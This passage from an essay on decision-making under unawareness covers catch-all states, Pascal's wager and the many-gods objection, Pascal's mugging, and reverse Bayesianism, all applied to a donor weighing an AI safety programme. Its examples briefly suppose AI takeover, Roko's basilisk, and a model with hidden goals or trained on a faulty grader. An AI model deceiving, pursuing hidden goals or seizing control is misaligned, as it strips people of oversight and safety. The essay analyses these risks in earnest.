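Some theorists think a person can value unconsidered possibilities only by how she feels about surprises in general. Steele and Stefánsson find this view in a 2017 model by Karni and Vierø, where the value someone gives the catch-all reflects how much she likes being surprised. The philosopher L. A. Paul similarly thinks that someone can value an experience unlike any she has had only for what it would reveal to her.

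This works well for an arts festival, another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples. People go partly hoping to discover artists they have never heard of, so enjoying the surprise is one of the benefits. But the donor is choosing on behalf of everyone an AI catastrophe would affect. If she put 500 units in the catch-all because she enjoys surprises, and a nervous colleague put in −500, they would make opposite decisions on the same evidence about what the programme does for other people. Steele and Stefánsson also reject the view as a general account. They allow that attitudes to surprise may matter more than usual when people value a catch-all, but they think people mostly value it as they would any vaguely described event, by drawing on what they already know.

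### Whether a catch-all makes unawareness ordinary

Greaves and MacAskill hold that someone who has added a catch-all can act on her present assessment, just as she could if she lacked any other kind of information. Someone who leaves his umbrella at home because the forecast gives a 5% chance of rain hasn't acted irrationally, even if he gets wet.

Greaves and MacAskill's own example of longtermists in the Middle Ages shows how little protection this gives. Suppose one of them is choosing between paying for forced conversions and paying for scholarship. On her list, the conversions lead by 90 units. Following their recommendation, she puts 20% on a catch-all and assumes that the unknown effects cancel out, so the conversions still lead by 72 and she pays for them. But her catch-all includes the benefits of modern science, which favour scholarship by far more than the 360 units needed to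 change her decision.

They could reply that she chose rationally and was unlucky, but that depends on whether zero was a reasonable value for her catch-all. If it was reasonable because she knew nothing either way, it may also be reasonable for a donor today, though the donor could still be making the same kind of mistake. But if a medieval thinker should have suspected that she understood very little about what shapes history, then zero was not reasonable, and a donor today needs a better reason for her own figure than a lack of evidence.

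Critics object that any value for the catch-all is arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this complaint about their inputs in general. But they reply that a number can be unreasonable even if no watertight argument rules it out, and they think the much lower inputs that would make their argument fail are unreasonable. However, all of those inputs are positive, so lowering them can shrink the benefit of AI safety work almost to nothing but can't turn it into a harm, whereas an unlisted effect could. In a related criticism, DiGiovanni says that Greaves and MacAskill greatly understate how easily such work could backfire when they claim that no reasonable view puts the benefit of reducing AI risk as low as 0.001 lives per $100.

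The objection is weaker than it may seem, because a decision can be justified even if it uses an arbitrary number. If *q* is 1%, the donor could give the catch-all any value above −8,910 and still fund the programme. She needn't defend a particular value if she has reason to think that so small a programme couldn't raise the risk of catastrophe by nearly a full percentage point. If *q* is 50%, she would have to show that the programme does less than 90 units of net harm in the futures she hasn't considered. She would then have to rule out a rise of 0.008 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe, an effect smaller than the benefit she is counting on, without knowing what might cause it.

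## Testing the argument against imagined opposite outcomes

A critic can challenge the donor's argument by describing one future in which the safety programme causes an AI catastrophe, and asking why it doesn't cancel out the future in which the programme prevents one. He doesn't need to estimate everything the donor has left out. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection, and critics first used it against Pascal's wager. It is nearly fatal to arguments with infinite stakes, but much weaker against those with finite stakes, like the donor's.

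### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century French mathematician, thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists, but that believing in God was the best bet. In this table, *p* is the probability that God exists:

| | God exists (*p*) | God doesn't exist (1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Don't believe | finite | finite | finite |

If God exists, believers gain an eternity of happiness, and whatever they give up in this life is finite. Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, so it doesn't matter whether *p*, the probability that God exists, is one half or one in a billion. Disputing *p* avoids the conclusion only for someone certain that there is no God. Pascal knew that people can't simply decide to believe, so betting on God includes taking steps that might lead to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's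 *Pascal's Wager* quotes Ian Hacking calling the argument "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

### Rival religions and invented gods

Denis Diderot complained in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal. If one god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected value, and the wager can't choose between them. But this doesn't help an atheist, because unbelief still has only finite expected value, as Duncan points out in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. Some defenders of the wager therefore tell atheists to pick a religion and hope it is the right one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "ecumenical" response.

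Critics can answer it by inventing a god who saves people who didn't believe and annihilates those who did:

| | A god who saves Christians | A god who saves Muslims | A god who saves sceptics | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Every row now has infinite expected value. The atheist only has to admit that the probability of the sceptics' god isn't exactly zero. Such gods are easy to invent. James Cargile proposed a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating its own number more than anything else. If some gods also punish people for ever, a row can contain both ∞ and −∞, and its expected value, ∞ − ∞, is then undefined.

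The infinite reward in Pascal's wager causes a problem even without rival gods. Someone could toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so by Pascal's reasoning the coin toss is as good as believing. Going out for a hamburger is just as good, if there is some chance the person will end up believing anyway. Alan Hájek argues that this problem also affects people who doubt the wager, as long as they give some positive probability to Pascal being right about their situation.

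Critics can counter Pascal's wager by inventing a god who punishes belief, because Pascal claimed that any positive probability was enough. The same objection applies to anyone who argues that AI might destroy infinite value and that any chance of preventing this outweighs all finite goods. A critic can reply that trying to prevent the loss also has some chance of causing it.

### Which gods to take seriously

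One way to defend Pascal's wager is to exclude invented gods from the decision table. Jeff Jordan, a philosopher who has defended the wager for decades, would include only gods backed by a living tradition, because generations of believers and critics have examined them. He compares leaving out the rest to ignoring the chance that a tossed coin will land on its edge.

Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, is sympathetic to the wager but thinks tradition carries little weight. People believed for centuries that demons spread disease, and that didn't make the belief any more probable. An appeal to religious tradition is also unlikely to persuade atheists, the wager's intended audience. A rule that AI scenarios need a tradition behind them would have excluded an AI takeover until quite recently, since hardly anyone had discussed it.

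Pasternack prefers rules that any decision table must satisfy. For example, a table must have a stable link between choices and outcomes, so he excludes trickster gods who reward one follower and punish another on a whim. But a god who reliably rewards unbelief passes this test. Pasternack doesn't claim that one rule can exclude every invented god, and hopes to remove them one category at a time.

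Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, complains that philosophers invent gods with strange motives, and says that safety engineers at nuclear power plants can't indulge in that kind of invention. He thinks Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of about 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that educated Parisians also knew about Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism. Franklin seems right about the engineers, but they don't have to dismiss a failure just because they have never heard of it. They can ask what would have to break for it to happen. An AI donor who refused to consider any backfire that her colleagues hadn't discussed would be following Jordan rather than the engineers.

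### Comparing chances of the same prize

George Schlesinger accepts that several gods may offer infinite rewards, and recommends betting on the most probable. Duncan shows the appeal of this advice with two lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. The first ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and the second wins if the marble is white. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet anyone choosing between them should obviously take the first.

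Schlesinger's rule is hard to justify. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, explains that the usual case for maximising expected value depends on a theorem about people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. One axiom requires that a larger chance of the better prize is always preferable. Another requires that if a good lunch is better than nothing and worse than salvation, some gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good as the lunch. Both axioms fail when values are infinite, because any positive chance of salvation is worth infinitely more than lunch, and a zero chance is worth nothing. A defender who adds Schlesinger's rule therefore can't use the theorem to support it, and without some other theory of preferences the rule looks ad hoc.

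Bartha tries to supply that theory. He drops the idea of giving each outcome a value of its own, and uses relative utilities, which compare two outcomes against a third. When the values are finite, the relative utility of *A* to *B*, measured from a baseline *Z*, is:

(value of *A* − value of *Z*) ÷ (value of *B* − value of *Z*)

The ratio can be infinite when *A* is salvation and *B* is an earthly pleasure, so salvation still outweighs everything else. But certain salvation is only twice as good as a 50% chance of it, and in Duncan's lottery the first ticket is 999,999 times as good as the second. Bartha can therefore treat the prize as infinite without making every chance of it equally good.

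This answers the claim that any positive probability of a sceptics' god defeats the wager, but it doesn't show which god is the most probable. In later work, Bartha has a person repeatedly revise her probabilities according to how good a bet each god seemed in the previous round, and accepts only probabilities that remain stable under this process. Some of these favour Pascal's God. But anyone who thinks beliefs should follow the evidence may well object to making a god more probable because it is a better bet.

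### What changes with finite stakes

Duncan makes probabilities matter in a simpler way. He replaces infinity with *H*, a finite number as large as anyone likes. Christianity is then a better bet than unbelief if:

probability of the Christians' god − probability of the sceptics' god > *f* ÷ *H*

Here *f* stands for the ordinary gains and losses of this life. Since *H* is enormous, the right-hand side is almost zero, and the better bet is on the more probable god.

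The same formula works for the donor. Write *a* for the probability that the programme averts a catastrophe and *c* for the probability that it causes one. Then:

programme's lead = (*a* − *c*) × 1,000,000 − 10

She should fund it if *a* exceeds *c* by more than 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00001. Suppose again that her 0.0001 counts only the ways the programme might succeed, so *a* is 0.0001.

| Probability that the programme causes a catastrophe | Programme's lead |
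|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 0.000001 | 89 |
| 0.00001 | 80 |
| 0.00005 | 40 |
| 0.00009 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | −10 |

As before, the lead disappears once that probability reaches 0.00009, so an imagined backfire must be nine-tenths as probable as the success to cancel the lead. A critic who invents a backfire with a probability of one in a million reduces the lead by only one unit, though the same invention would have been enough to defeat Pascal's wager.

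A critic could reach the threshold with ninety separate backfires, each with a probability of one in a million. Describing one backfire in ninety versions wouldn't be enough, because the versions would have to divide its probability among them. For the same reason, Cargile's endless supply of gods doesn't make it more likely that some such god exists.

He could also invent an outcome worse than the original. If the imagined backfire would destroy ten times as much value as an ordinary AI catastrophe, a tenth of the probability, 0.000009, would give it the same expected loss. So the donor has to compare probability multiplied by value on each side.

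As with the catch-all, higher stakes on both sides don't make her choice safer. If *c* were slightly larger than *a*, at 0.00011, the programme would be 20 units behind if a catastrophe would lose a million units, and 10,010 behind if it would lose a billion. As the stakes grow, the certain loss of 10 units matters less, and her decision depends more on whether the programme is likelier to help or to harm.

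Duncan still thinks that Pascal's wager fails, because nobody can tell whether a god who rewards belief is more probable than one who rewards unbelief. Christians can cite scripture in favor of the first, but he considers it very weak evidence. He also finds it slightly less absurd that a good god would hide the evidence and reward people for respecting its absence than that he would reward them for believing anyway. He gives either god much less than a 1% chance of existing, and doubts that anyone can weigh such considerations precisely enough to detect a 0.001% difference between their probabilities.

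The donor faces a similar difficulty, because she has to tell 0.0001 from 0.00009. People usually design safety programmes to reduce risk, which gives her some reason to expect *a* to be larger, but she also needs to know how often such programmes go wrong. A critic who merely imagines a backfire hasn't defeated her argument, but she can't ignore him just because he hasn't given a probability for it.

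### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a finite variant of Pascal's wager, which he called Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger asks the donor for her money and promises to use magical powers to do an enormous amount of good with it. She thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. If he promises 10¹⁴ units of good, paying him has an expected value of 100 units, the same as funding the programme. If she hesitates, he can promise more.

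She might reply that she should believe larger promises less. If multiplying the promise by 100 also makes the story 100 times less credible, its expected value doesn't rise. But it is hard to show that credibility must fall that fast. The many-gods objection is a better answer. Someone with such powers might be testing whether people give in to absurd demands, and might destroy the same amount of value if she pays. She has no evidence that either story is more probable, so the size of his promise gives her no reason to hand over the money.

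The programme's 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe is far larger than the mugger's odds. It is about the same as an American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year, which is high enough to make wearing a seat belt sensible. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 reduces AI risk by one in a trillion is much closer to the mugger's odds, but the figure is tiny mostly because $100 is a small part of a large effort. On the same estimate, $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A small donor can start by asking whether the whole effort does more good than harm. If it does, her share does too on average. If nobody can tell, dividing the effort into smaller donations won't make the answer any clearer.

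### When precautions could be catastrophic

Neil Manson used the many-gods objection against the precautionary principle in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that Manson found three parts in every version of the principle: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. He targeted a version he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever, for all anyone knows, an activity could be catastrophic.

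Suppose someone argues that burning fossil fuels could make the planet uninhabitable, so governments must ban it. A critic can imagine the ban wrecking the world economy and leading to a nuclear war. Since that is also possible, the catastrophe principle forbids the ban as well. Manson argues that any remedy could lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the mere possibility of catastrophe can't justify a remedy.

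Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) respond to an earlier version of Manson's objection in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*. They answer that the principle requires people to act without full scientific proof, but doesn't require them to act without any evidence. They couldn't find an authoritative version that did. They also suggest ignoring risks below some minimum probability, known as a *de minimis* level. In their example, an imaginary food colouring has one chance in 10¹⁹ of giving someone cancer over a 70-year life. A regulator who ignored risks that small could permit the colouring and still ban more dangerous additives. She would only need to know that the probability was below the limit, not its exact value.

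Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can say how much evidence the principle should require. If a bare possibility is enough, Manson's objection applies. If the standard is too high, the principle leaves out the scientifically uncertain cases that people wanted it to cover.

If the donor ignored any effect less likely than 1 in 1,000, she could dismiss nearly every imagined backfire, but she would also have to dismiss the programme's 1 in 10,000 chance of success. She might instead apply the threshold to the catastrophe, whose probability is about 10% whatever she does. The catastrophe would then stay in her table, but she would have no reason to leave out ways the programme might cause it. Ignoring small chances of harm while counting equally small chances of success would bias the comparison in the programme's favour.

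### Wagers about building AI

Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, applies Pascal's reasoning to the view that nobody should create advanced AI because it might destroy humanity. He treats human extinction as perhaps an infinite loss, which would outweigh any finite benefit as long as extinction is plausible. He then points out that humanity might also die out because it failed to build AI that could have saved it. He finds both kinds of extinction plausible, so he says their infinite losses cancel out. That leaves only finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that it is better to build AI.

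The arithmetic doesn't support this. Both building AI and not building it have an expected value of minus infinity, and adding a finite benefit to minus infinity leaves it unchanged. On Pascal's own terms, the two options are tied, so the end of poverty can't break the tie. (If Leben subtracted one total from the other, he would get an undefined result, not zero.)

With finite losses, the catastrophes cancel out only if they are equally probable. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 1,000,000 units, that building AI has a 10% chance of causing it, and that never building AI has a 1% chance of leading to it. Building AI is then the better choice only if its other benefits exceed 90,000 units.

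Leben's table also leaves out the option of building AI later. If doing without AI for a century carries a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by a full percentage point and had no other large effects. Catastrophe β is therefore a stronger argument against giving up AI permanently than against waiting a few years.

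A stranger AI wager, known as Roko's basilisk, appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2010. It involves a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help build it. The obvious reply is that another AI might punish people who did help.

Developers build AI systems to do useful work, so future AIs won't be a random sample of all possible minds. Some kinds are much more likely than others, which is a good reason not to use the many-gods objection against every prediction about AI. But an AI's usefulness gives little indication of whether it would punish people for helping or for failing to help, so the basilisk still isn't clearly more likely than its opposite.

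Ordinary arguments about AI takeover do give a reason to expect harm. Leben summarises one from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which says that an AI could have a very wide range of values, most of which would eventually conflict with ours, and that a powerful enough system might resolve the conflict by exterminating us. Someone can dispute each step, but an equally detailed argument for the opposite conclusion would have to explain why powerful systems will tend to share our values or leave us alone.

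### Where a high risk helps

People who work on AI safety often deny that they are making a Pascal's wager. Pascal meant his argument to work even if God's existence was extremely improbable, but many of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and preparing for a risk that large is ordinary prudence.

They are right that a risk this high makes AI catastrophe very different from the sceptics' god. It also means that a government can justify acting without assuming an astronomically large future. If it could cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would have one chance in 20 of preventing a catastrophe, and saving people already alive might well justify the cost. A high risk also strengthens the donor's case, but only if her programme removes a fixed share of the risk rather than a fixed 0.01 percentage points.

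But critics who mention Pascal often mean a different probability, such as the chance that the future will contain 10²⁴ people or that one donation will make a difference. Some add that a high risk of extinction makes such a vast future even less likely. That is true, but it doesn't by itself reduce the value of averting an AI catastrophe, which depends on how large the future would be if humanity survived AI. Someone can put the risk from AI at 90% without thinking that survivors would have a short future.

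A high risk from AI can't make up for not knowing what the programme does, because the programme might increase the risk instead of reducing it. If it raises the risk by a thousandth of the current level, the programme will be 110 units behind the rival when the risk is 10%, and 510 units behind when the risk is 50%. So evidence that AI is dangerous shows that a good programme would be valuable, but the donor still needs evidence that this programme would reduce the risk.

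### Searching equally hard in both directions

Hansson's (2005) *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* offers a way to test arguments that depend on what might happen. He was writing about nanotechnology, whose supporters promised cures for major diseases while its opponents warned of self-replicating machines that might replace humanity. He thinks a bare possibility is sometimes reason enough to act. If someone in an arms factory is about to put a newly made pistol to his head and pull the trigger for fun, it is sensible to warn him that it might be loaded, because nothing comparably important could be lost by putting it down.

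Most choices have possible benefits and harms on both sides, so Hansson proposes two tests. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, an army could use insect-sized flying robots to attack people, but governments could also use them to gather intelligence, which might help prevent wars. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether the effect would be just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any useful new technology, including those that would get the funding instead.

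The donor can use these tests on her critic's suggestions as well as her own. Suppose he says funding the programme might lead to a world war. She can reply that spending the money elsewhere might do so too, and leave that possibility out unless he can explain why the programme makes it more likely. If he says the programme's research could help developers build dangerous systems sooner, she can't dismiss it so easily, because he has described a mechanism that doesn't apply to the rival use of the money.

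She should be just as demanding about the programme's benefits. If its researchers expect to find a dangerous flaw in the way developers train AI systems, she should ask whether someone else would find it in time anyway, and what developers would do with the discovery. They might fix the flaw, or become confident enough to release a system they would otherwise have held back.

This comparison is fair only if she has looked hard for both kinds of effect. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that others have already raised, and against choosing those that suit one's existing opinion. Suppose the donor's advisers spent 200 hours working out how the programme could succeed and 10 hours on how it might backfire. They put the probability of averting a catastrophe at 0.0001 and that of causing one at 0.00001, so the programme leads by 80 units. She could then pay well-informed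 sceptics to spend 190 hours looking for other ways it might backfire. If they raise the probability of causing a catastrophe to 0.00003, the programme still leads by 60 units, but if they raise it to 0.00012, it falls 30 units behind.

Spending equal hours on each search doesn't guarantee that both are equally thorough, since one kind of effect may be harder to notice. The sceptics may also exaggerate what they find. Before accepting their estimate, she should ask how each backfire would happen and whether it could happen just as easily without the programme. She should ask her advisers the same questions about each way they expect the programme to succeed.

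Hansson points out that an equally plausible opposite outcome may only cancel an argument, without showing that one should do the reverse. If the donor has good reason to think that the programme is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to avert one, she has no reason to campaign against it, but she should take the sure 10. Her choice is harder if she can say only that the programme's probability of causing a catastrophe is between 0.00002 and 0.0002. The programme could then be anywhere from 70 units better than the sure 10 to 110 units worse, and she couldn't work out which from learning alone that the overall risk of an AI catastrophe is 50% instead of 10%.

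## Revising the numbers when a new possibility comes to light

Eventually a colleague or critic will point out a possibility the donor never considered. She then has to assign it a credence and lower her existing credences by the same total.

Her formula for omitted states, (1 − *q*) × *D* + *q* × *d*, is based on the assumption that noticing a new state lowers the old credences but keeps their ratios the same. Some economists and philosophers have made this a general rule. It works in many cases, but when it fails, the donor has to recalculate *D* as well.

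### Scaling the old credences down

The usual rule for learning is conditionalisation. When someone learns that *E* is true, and nothing more, her new credence in each claim should be her old credence in that claim given *E*, which she can calculate with Bayes' theorem.

Suppose someone has credences of 0.5 for sun, 0.3 for cloud and 0.2 for rain, and then learns that it won't rain. She divides the two remaining credences by their sum, 0.8, which gives 0.625 for sun and 0.375 for cloud. Sun is still five-thirds as likely as cloud.

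If she has never thought of mist, she has no old credence in it to update. Treating that credence as zero doesn't help, because conditionalising never raises a credence of zero. She also has no evidence *E* to conditionalise on, because when mist first occurs to her, she hasn't learned that anything is true.

Karni and Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism for such cases in 2013. Write P for her credences before the discovery and P⁺ for those after it. For any two incompatible possibilities *A* and *B* that she already thought might be true:

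P⁺(*A*) ÷ P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) ÷ P(*B*)

Suppose an analyst gives 0.6 to "humans keep control" and 0.4 to "sudden takeover". He then notices a third possibility, "gradual loss of control", and gives it 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for the other two, so he multiplies each by 0.75 and gets 0.45 and 0.30. "Humans keep control" is still one and a half times as likely as "sudden takeover". This method is called reverse Bayesianism because, if he later learned that a gradual loss was impossible, conditionalising would take him back to 0.6 and 0.4.

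The rule allows probabilities other than 0.25 for the new possibility. If the analyst gave it 0.05, the old credences would become 0.57 and 0.38, and if he gave it 0.5, they would become 0.3 and 0.2. Karni and Vierø say that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new events, so the analyst has to find that number some other way.

The analyst does have a reason to change his old credences. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, describes a betting argument that applies here. With a credence of 0.6 that humans keep control and 0.4 that there is a sudden takeover, the analyst would pay £60 for a bet that pays £100 if humans keep control, and £40 for one that pays £100 if there is a sudden takeover. Together the bets cost £100, so he breaks even in both of the futures he had considered, loses £100 if humans lose control gradually, and makes a profit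 in none of them.

The case for keeping the ratio fixed is that the discovery seems to give him no reason to change it. In Karni and Vierø's version, if two actions differ only in the states he already had in mind, learning of another state shouldn't change which action he prefers. Under this rule, the new state can reverse a decision only through what the actions achieve in that state.

### When the new possibility is evidence about the old ones

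Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give three counterexamples. One comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had never thought of special relativity. Once Einstein proposed the theory and they accepted it, they became much more confident that the speed is the same for everyone. (This case is a little messy, since the physicists also had experimental evidence for the theory.)

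The second is more domestic. A man's partner says she is working late, and he sees her go into his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. Suppose he had given 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to their being just friends, and now gives 0.5 to a party. If planning a party means they are just friends, his credences might become:

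| | Affair | Just friends, no party | Just friends, planning a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| After | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

He initially thought an affair was four times as likely as friendship, but now he thinks friendship is more likely, at 0.6 against 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism would rule out this change, but he seems perfectly reasonable in making it.

In the third example, someone going to see a foreign film doesn't know whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that its language could be simple or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with simple language, which she associates with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. With invented numbers, she might start with a credence of 0.5 in each genre. She then gives 0.8 to simple language, and 0.7 to a thriller if the language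 is simple but 0.3 if it is difficult, which raises her credence in a thriller to 0.62. Her discovery is a refinement, meaning it only splits the possibilities she already had, so the rule can fail even when she adds no new column.

In all three cases, the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. The same can easily happen with AI. An analyst might take a model's false answers as a sign that it has hidden goals, until a colleague points out that a faulty grading program may have rewarded those answers during training. The analyst should then lower his odds that the model has hidden goals, even before anyone checks the program.

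Defenders of the rule can reply that "an affair" means something different once the man has thought of the party, so the rule doesn't apply. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this would remove most of what makes the rule interesting. A defender can also say that the filmgoer is only correcting sloppy reasoning, because she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she lacked the idea that connected the owner to the genre until the discovery supplied it. Finally, a defender can divide the change into two steps, in which awareness grows according to the rule and some further learning then alters the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens to prompt the second step. This last dispute hardly matters to someone revising a risk estimate, because she ends up with the same numbers whether she calls the change one step or two.

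A weaker rule survives the party. Steele and Stefánsson call it Awareness Rigidity, and it requires the old credences to stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true:

P⁺(*A* | *T*) = P(*A*)

Here *T* stands for "things are one of the ways I had already considered". For the suspicious man, *T* is "there is no party". Setting the party aside, he still thinks an affair is four times as likely as friendship (0.4 against 0.1), so he satisfies this rule while breaking the stronger one. But the rule fails in the film example. Every film has either simple or difficult language, so *T* covers every possibility, and the rule would require the filmgoer to keep her credence in a thriller at exactly 0.5.

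Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general conservative rule for awareness growth, meaning one that fixes in advance which old beliefs must stay the same. Conditionalisation can separate the beliefs that new evidence affects directly from those it doesn't. But a new possibility can change how any of the old ones relate to each other, so they see no clear way to make that separation when awareness grows. They leave open whether Awareness Rigidity might hold for expansions, which add possibilities incompatible with the old ones.

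In their book, Steele and Stefánsson show that the ratio between two old credences stays the same if two conditions hold. The two credences must be unchanged when the new possibility is set aside, and the new possibility must favour neither of them, either because it rules out both or because their ratio would be the same if it were true. This follows from the arithmetic and isn't a new norm, but it gives the donor two conditions to check. The party fails the second because it favours friendship.

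### Two discoveries with the same form

Even without any such evidence, the old credences may not determine what to do. Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) compares two cases. In one, a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower. Her credence is 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

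She can't keep every ratio fixed, because "Bob" and "a tenant" would then have to stay equally probable, leaving nothing for the other tenant. The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equal, perhaps at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability of "a tenant" then rises to 0.6.

The other case is a fair ten-pence coin. Someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and thinks the tails side always shows a lion. Then she learns that a few coins show Stonehenge instead. She should keep heads at 0.5 and divide the 0.5 for tails, perhaps into 0.4 for the lion and 0.1 for Stonehenge.

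The two sets of credences had the same structure before the discovery, but they should be revised in opposite ways. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism can give the right revision in both cases. The coin case also violates Awareness Rigidity, because heads and the lion were equally likely before the discovery and no longer are, even if we set Stonehenge aside.

The analyst who notices a gradual loss of control faces the same choice:

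| | Humans keep control | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control | Any loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
| Revised like the tenant | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Revised like the coin | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

How he should revise his 0.4 depends on where it came from. If he estimated how likely a sudden takeover was and gave the remainder to human control, the tenant is the better model, and the discovery should raise his probability that humans lose control in some way. If he started with good general evidence about how often people lose control of powerful technology, and a sudden takeover was the only way he could picture that happening, the coin is the better model.

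Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering. The guest would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant if the flat looked like shared accommodation, but astonished if she had stayed there many times and her friends had never mentioned anyone. Her earlier conscious credences could be the same in both situations, so something else must explain the difference. The explanation seems right for a forgotten or overlooked tenant. It is harder to believe that anyone had a hidden attitude towards a possibility that required a radically new concept, and Mahtani doesn't try to explain such cases.

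Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to rescue reverse Bayesianism by splitting the revision into two stages. A person first decides which of her new propositions correspond to which of her old ones, changing her earlier reasoning as little as she can. She then extends her credences to the new possibility. An analyst using this approach would first decide whether his old 0.4 belongs to "sudden takeover" or to "any loss of control", and then apply the ratio rule. That order seems right, but most of the difficulty is in the first stage, and Roussos leaves open how people should match the propositions in general.

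### What the arguments for conditionalisation support

Philosophers have good arguments for conditionalisation. Pettigrew tries to extend six of them to awareness growth and gets three different answers. The arguments come in pairs, one about the practical value of beliefs and one about their accuracy.

According to one pair of arguments, people should plan to revise their credences in whatever way has the highest expected value, judged by their current credences. To apply this, an analyst would need credences about which possibilities he might notice, but he can't consider a specific possibility without already having noticed it. He therefore can't calculate the expected value, so any revision is consistent with these arguments.

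Another pair, much like Steele and Stefánsson's reflection rule, requires his present credence to be a weighted average of the credences that his plan might lead him to. This still lets him move from 1/2 to 7/12 for no good reason, provided he would have moved to 5/12 after some other discovery. Pettigrew shows that when awareness could grow in more than one way, any revision has some plan of this kind that would justify it.

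The last two arguments use the old credences to judge the new ones directly. When a person uses her own credences to compare possible credences, her own always come out best. So if a discovery only splits the listed possibilities, these arguments imply that she should leave her old credences exactly as they were, but they imply nothing about expansions.

Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. In his example, someone thinks a friend is equally likely to be liberal, centrist or conservative, so she gives each possibility a third. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. She has no idea how common any of the four positions is, so she gives each a quarter, which raises her credence in "liberal" from a third to a half. Pettigrew considers that reasonable because she would have given the same credences if she had known about all four positions from the start.

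He argues that the old credences can guide a revision only as long as she still reasons from them. A discovery may make her reconsider them and decide that she would have started with different ones. Usually this affects only a few beliefs. Learning about a new political position may change her views about her friend's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

Asking what one would have believed from the start is a useful test, but dividing credence equally is dangerous with AI. Suppose someone gives 1/2 to catastrophe and 1/2 to no catastrophe, then reads about five kinds of catastrophe and divides her credence equally among those five and no catastrophe. Her credence in catastrophe jumps to 5/6, although she has only learned a more detailed classification. If she had instead divided the good outcomes into five kinds, it would have fallen to 1/6. Pettigrew allows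 equal division but doesn't require it, and anyone with independent evidence about the total should do what the coin-tosser does.

In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) shows how even slight doubt about one's credences can lead to a sudden change in them. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a set of credences that makes two claims equally likely, and 10% confident in a set that makes the first claim twice as likely as the second. She acts on the set she trusts most. She then becomes aware of a new question and has to extend each set to cover it. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to do this, and she considers ten ways of extending the first set but only one way of extending the second. If she divides her 90% evenly among the ten, each gets 9%, so she now trusts the extension of the second set most and acts as if the first claim were twice as likely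 as the second.

She divides her 90% equally among the ten versions, so each gets 9%. The other set's only version still has 10%, so it becomes her favourite. She now treats the first claim as twice as likely as the second, even though she preserved every ratio within each set. Greater initial confidence doesn't prevent the change of favourite. If she had been 99% confident and had considered a hundred versions, each would have got 0.99%, and the other set's only version would have become her favourite with 1%.

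Schipper sees this as either a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or a way to generalise it, so that a person can drop her old credences when a new idea makes her less confident in them. The result depends on her acting on a single favourite set of credences. If she averaged over all the sets, her credence in the first claim would be about 0.52 both before and after the new idea. The donor also has some reason to average, particularly if she relies on one favourite model of how AI will develop.

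### When a surprise overturns the old picture

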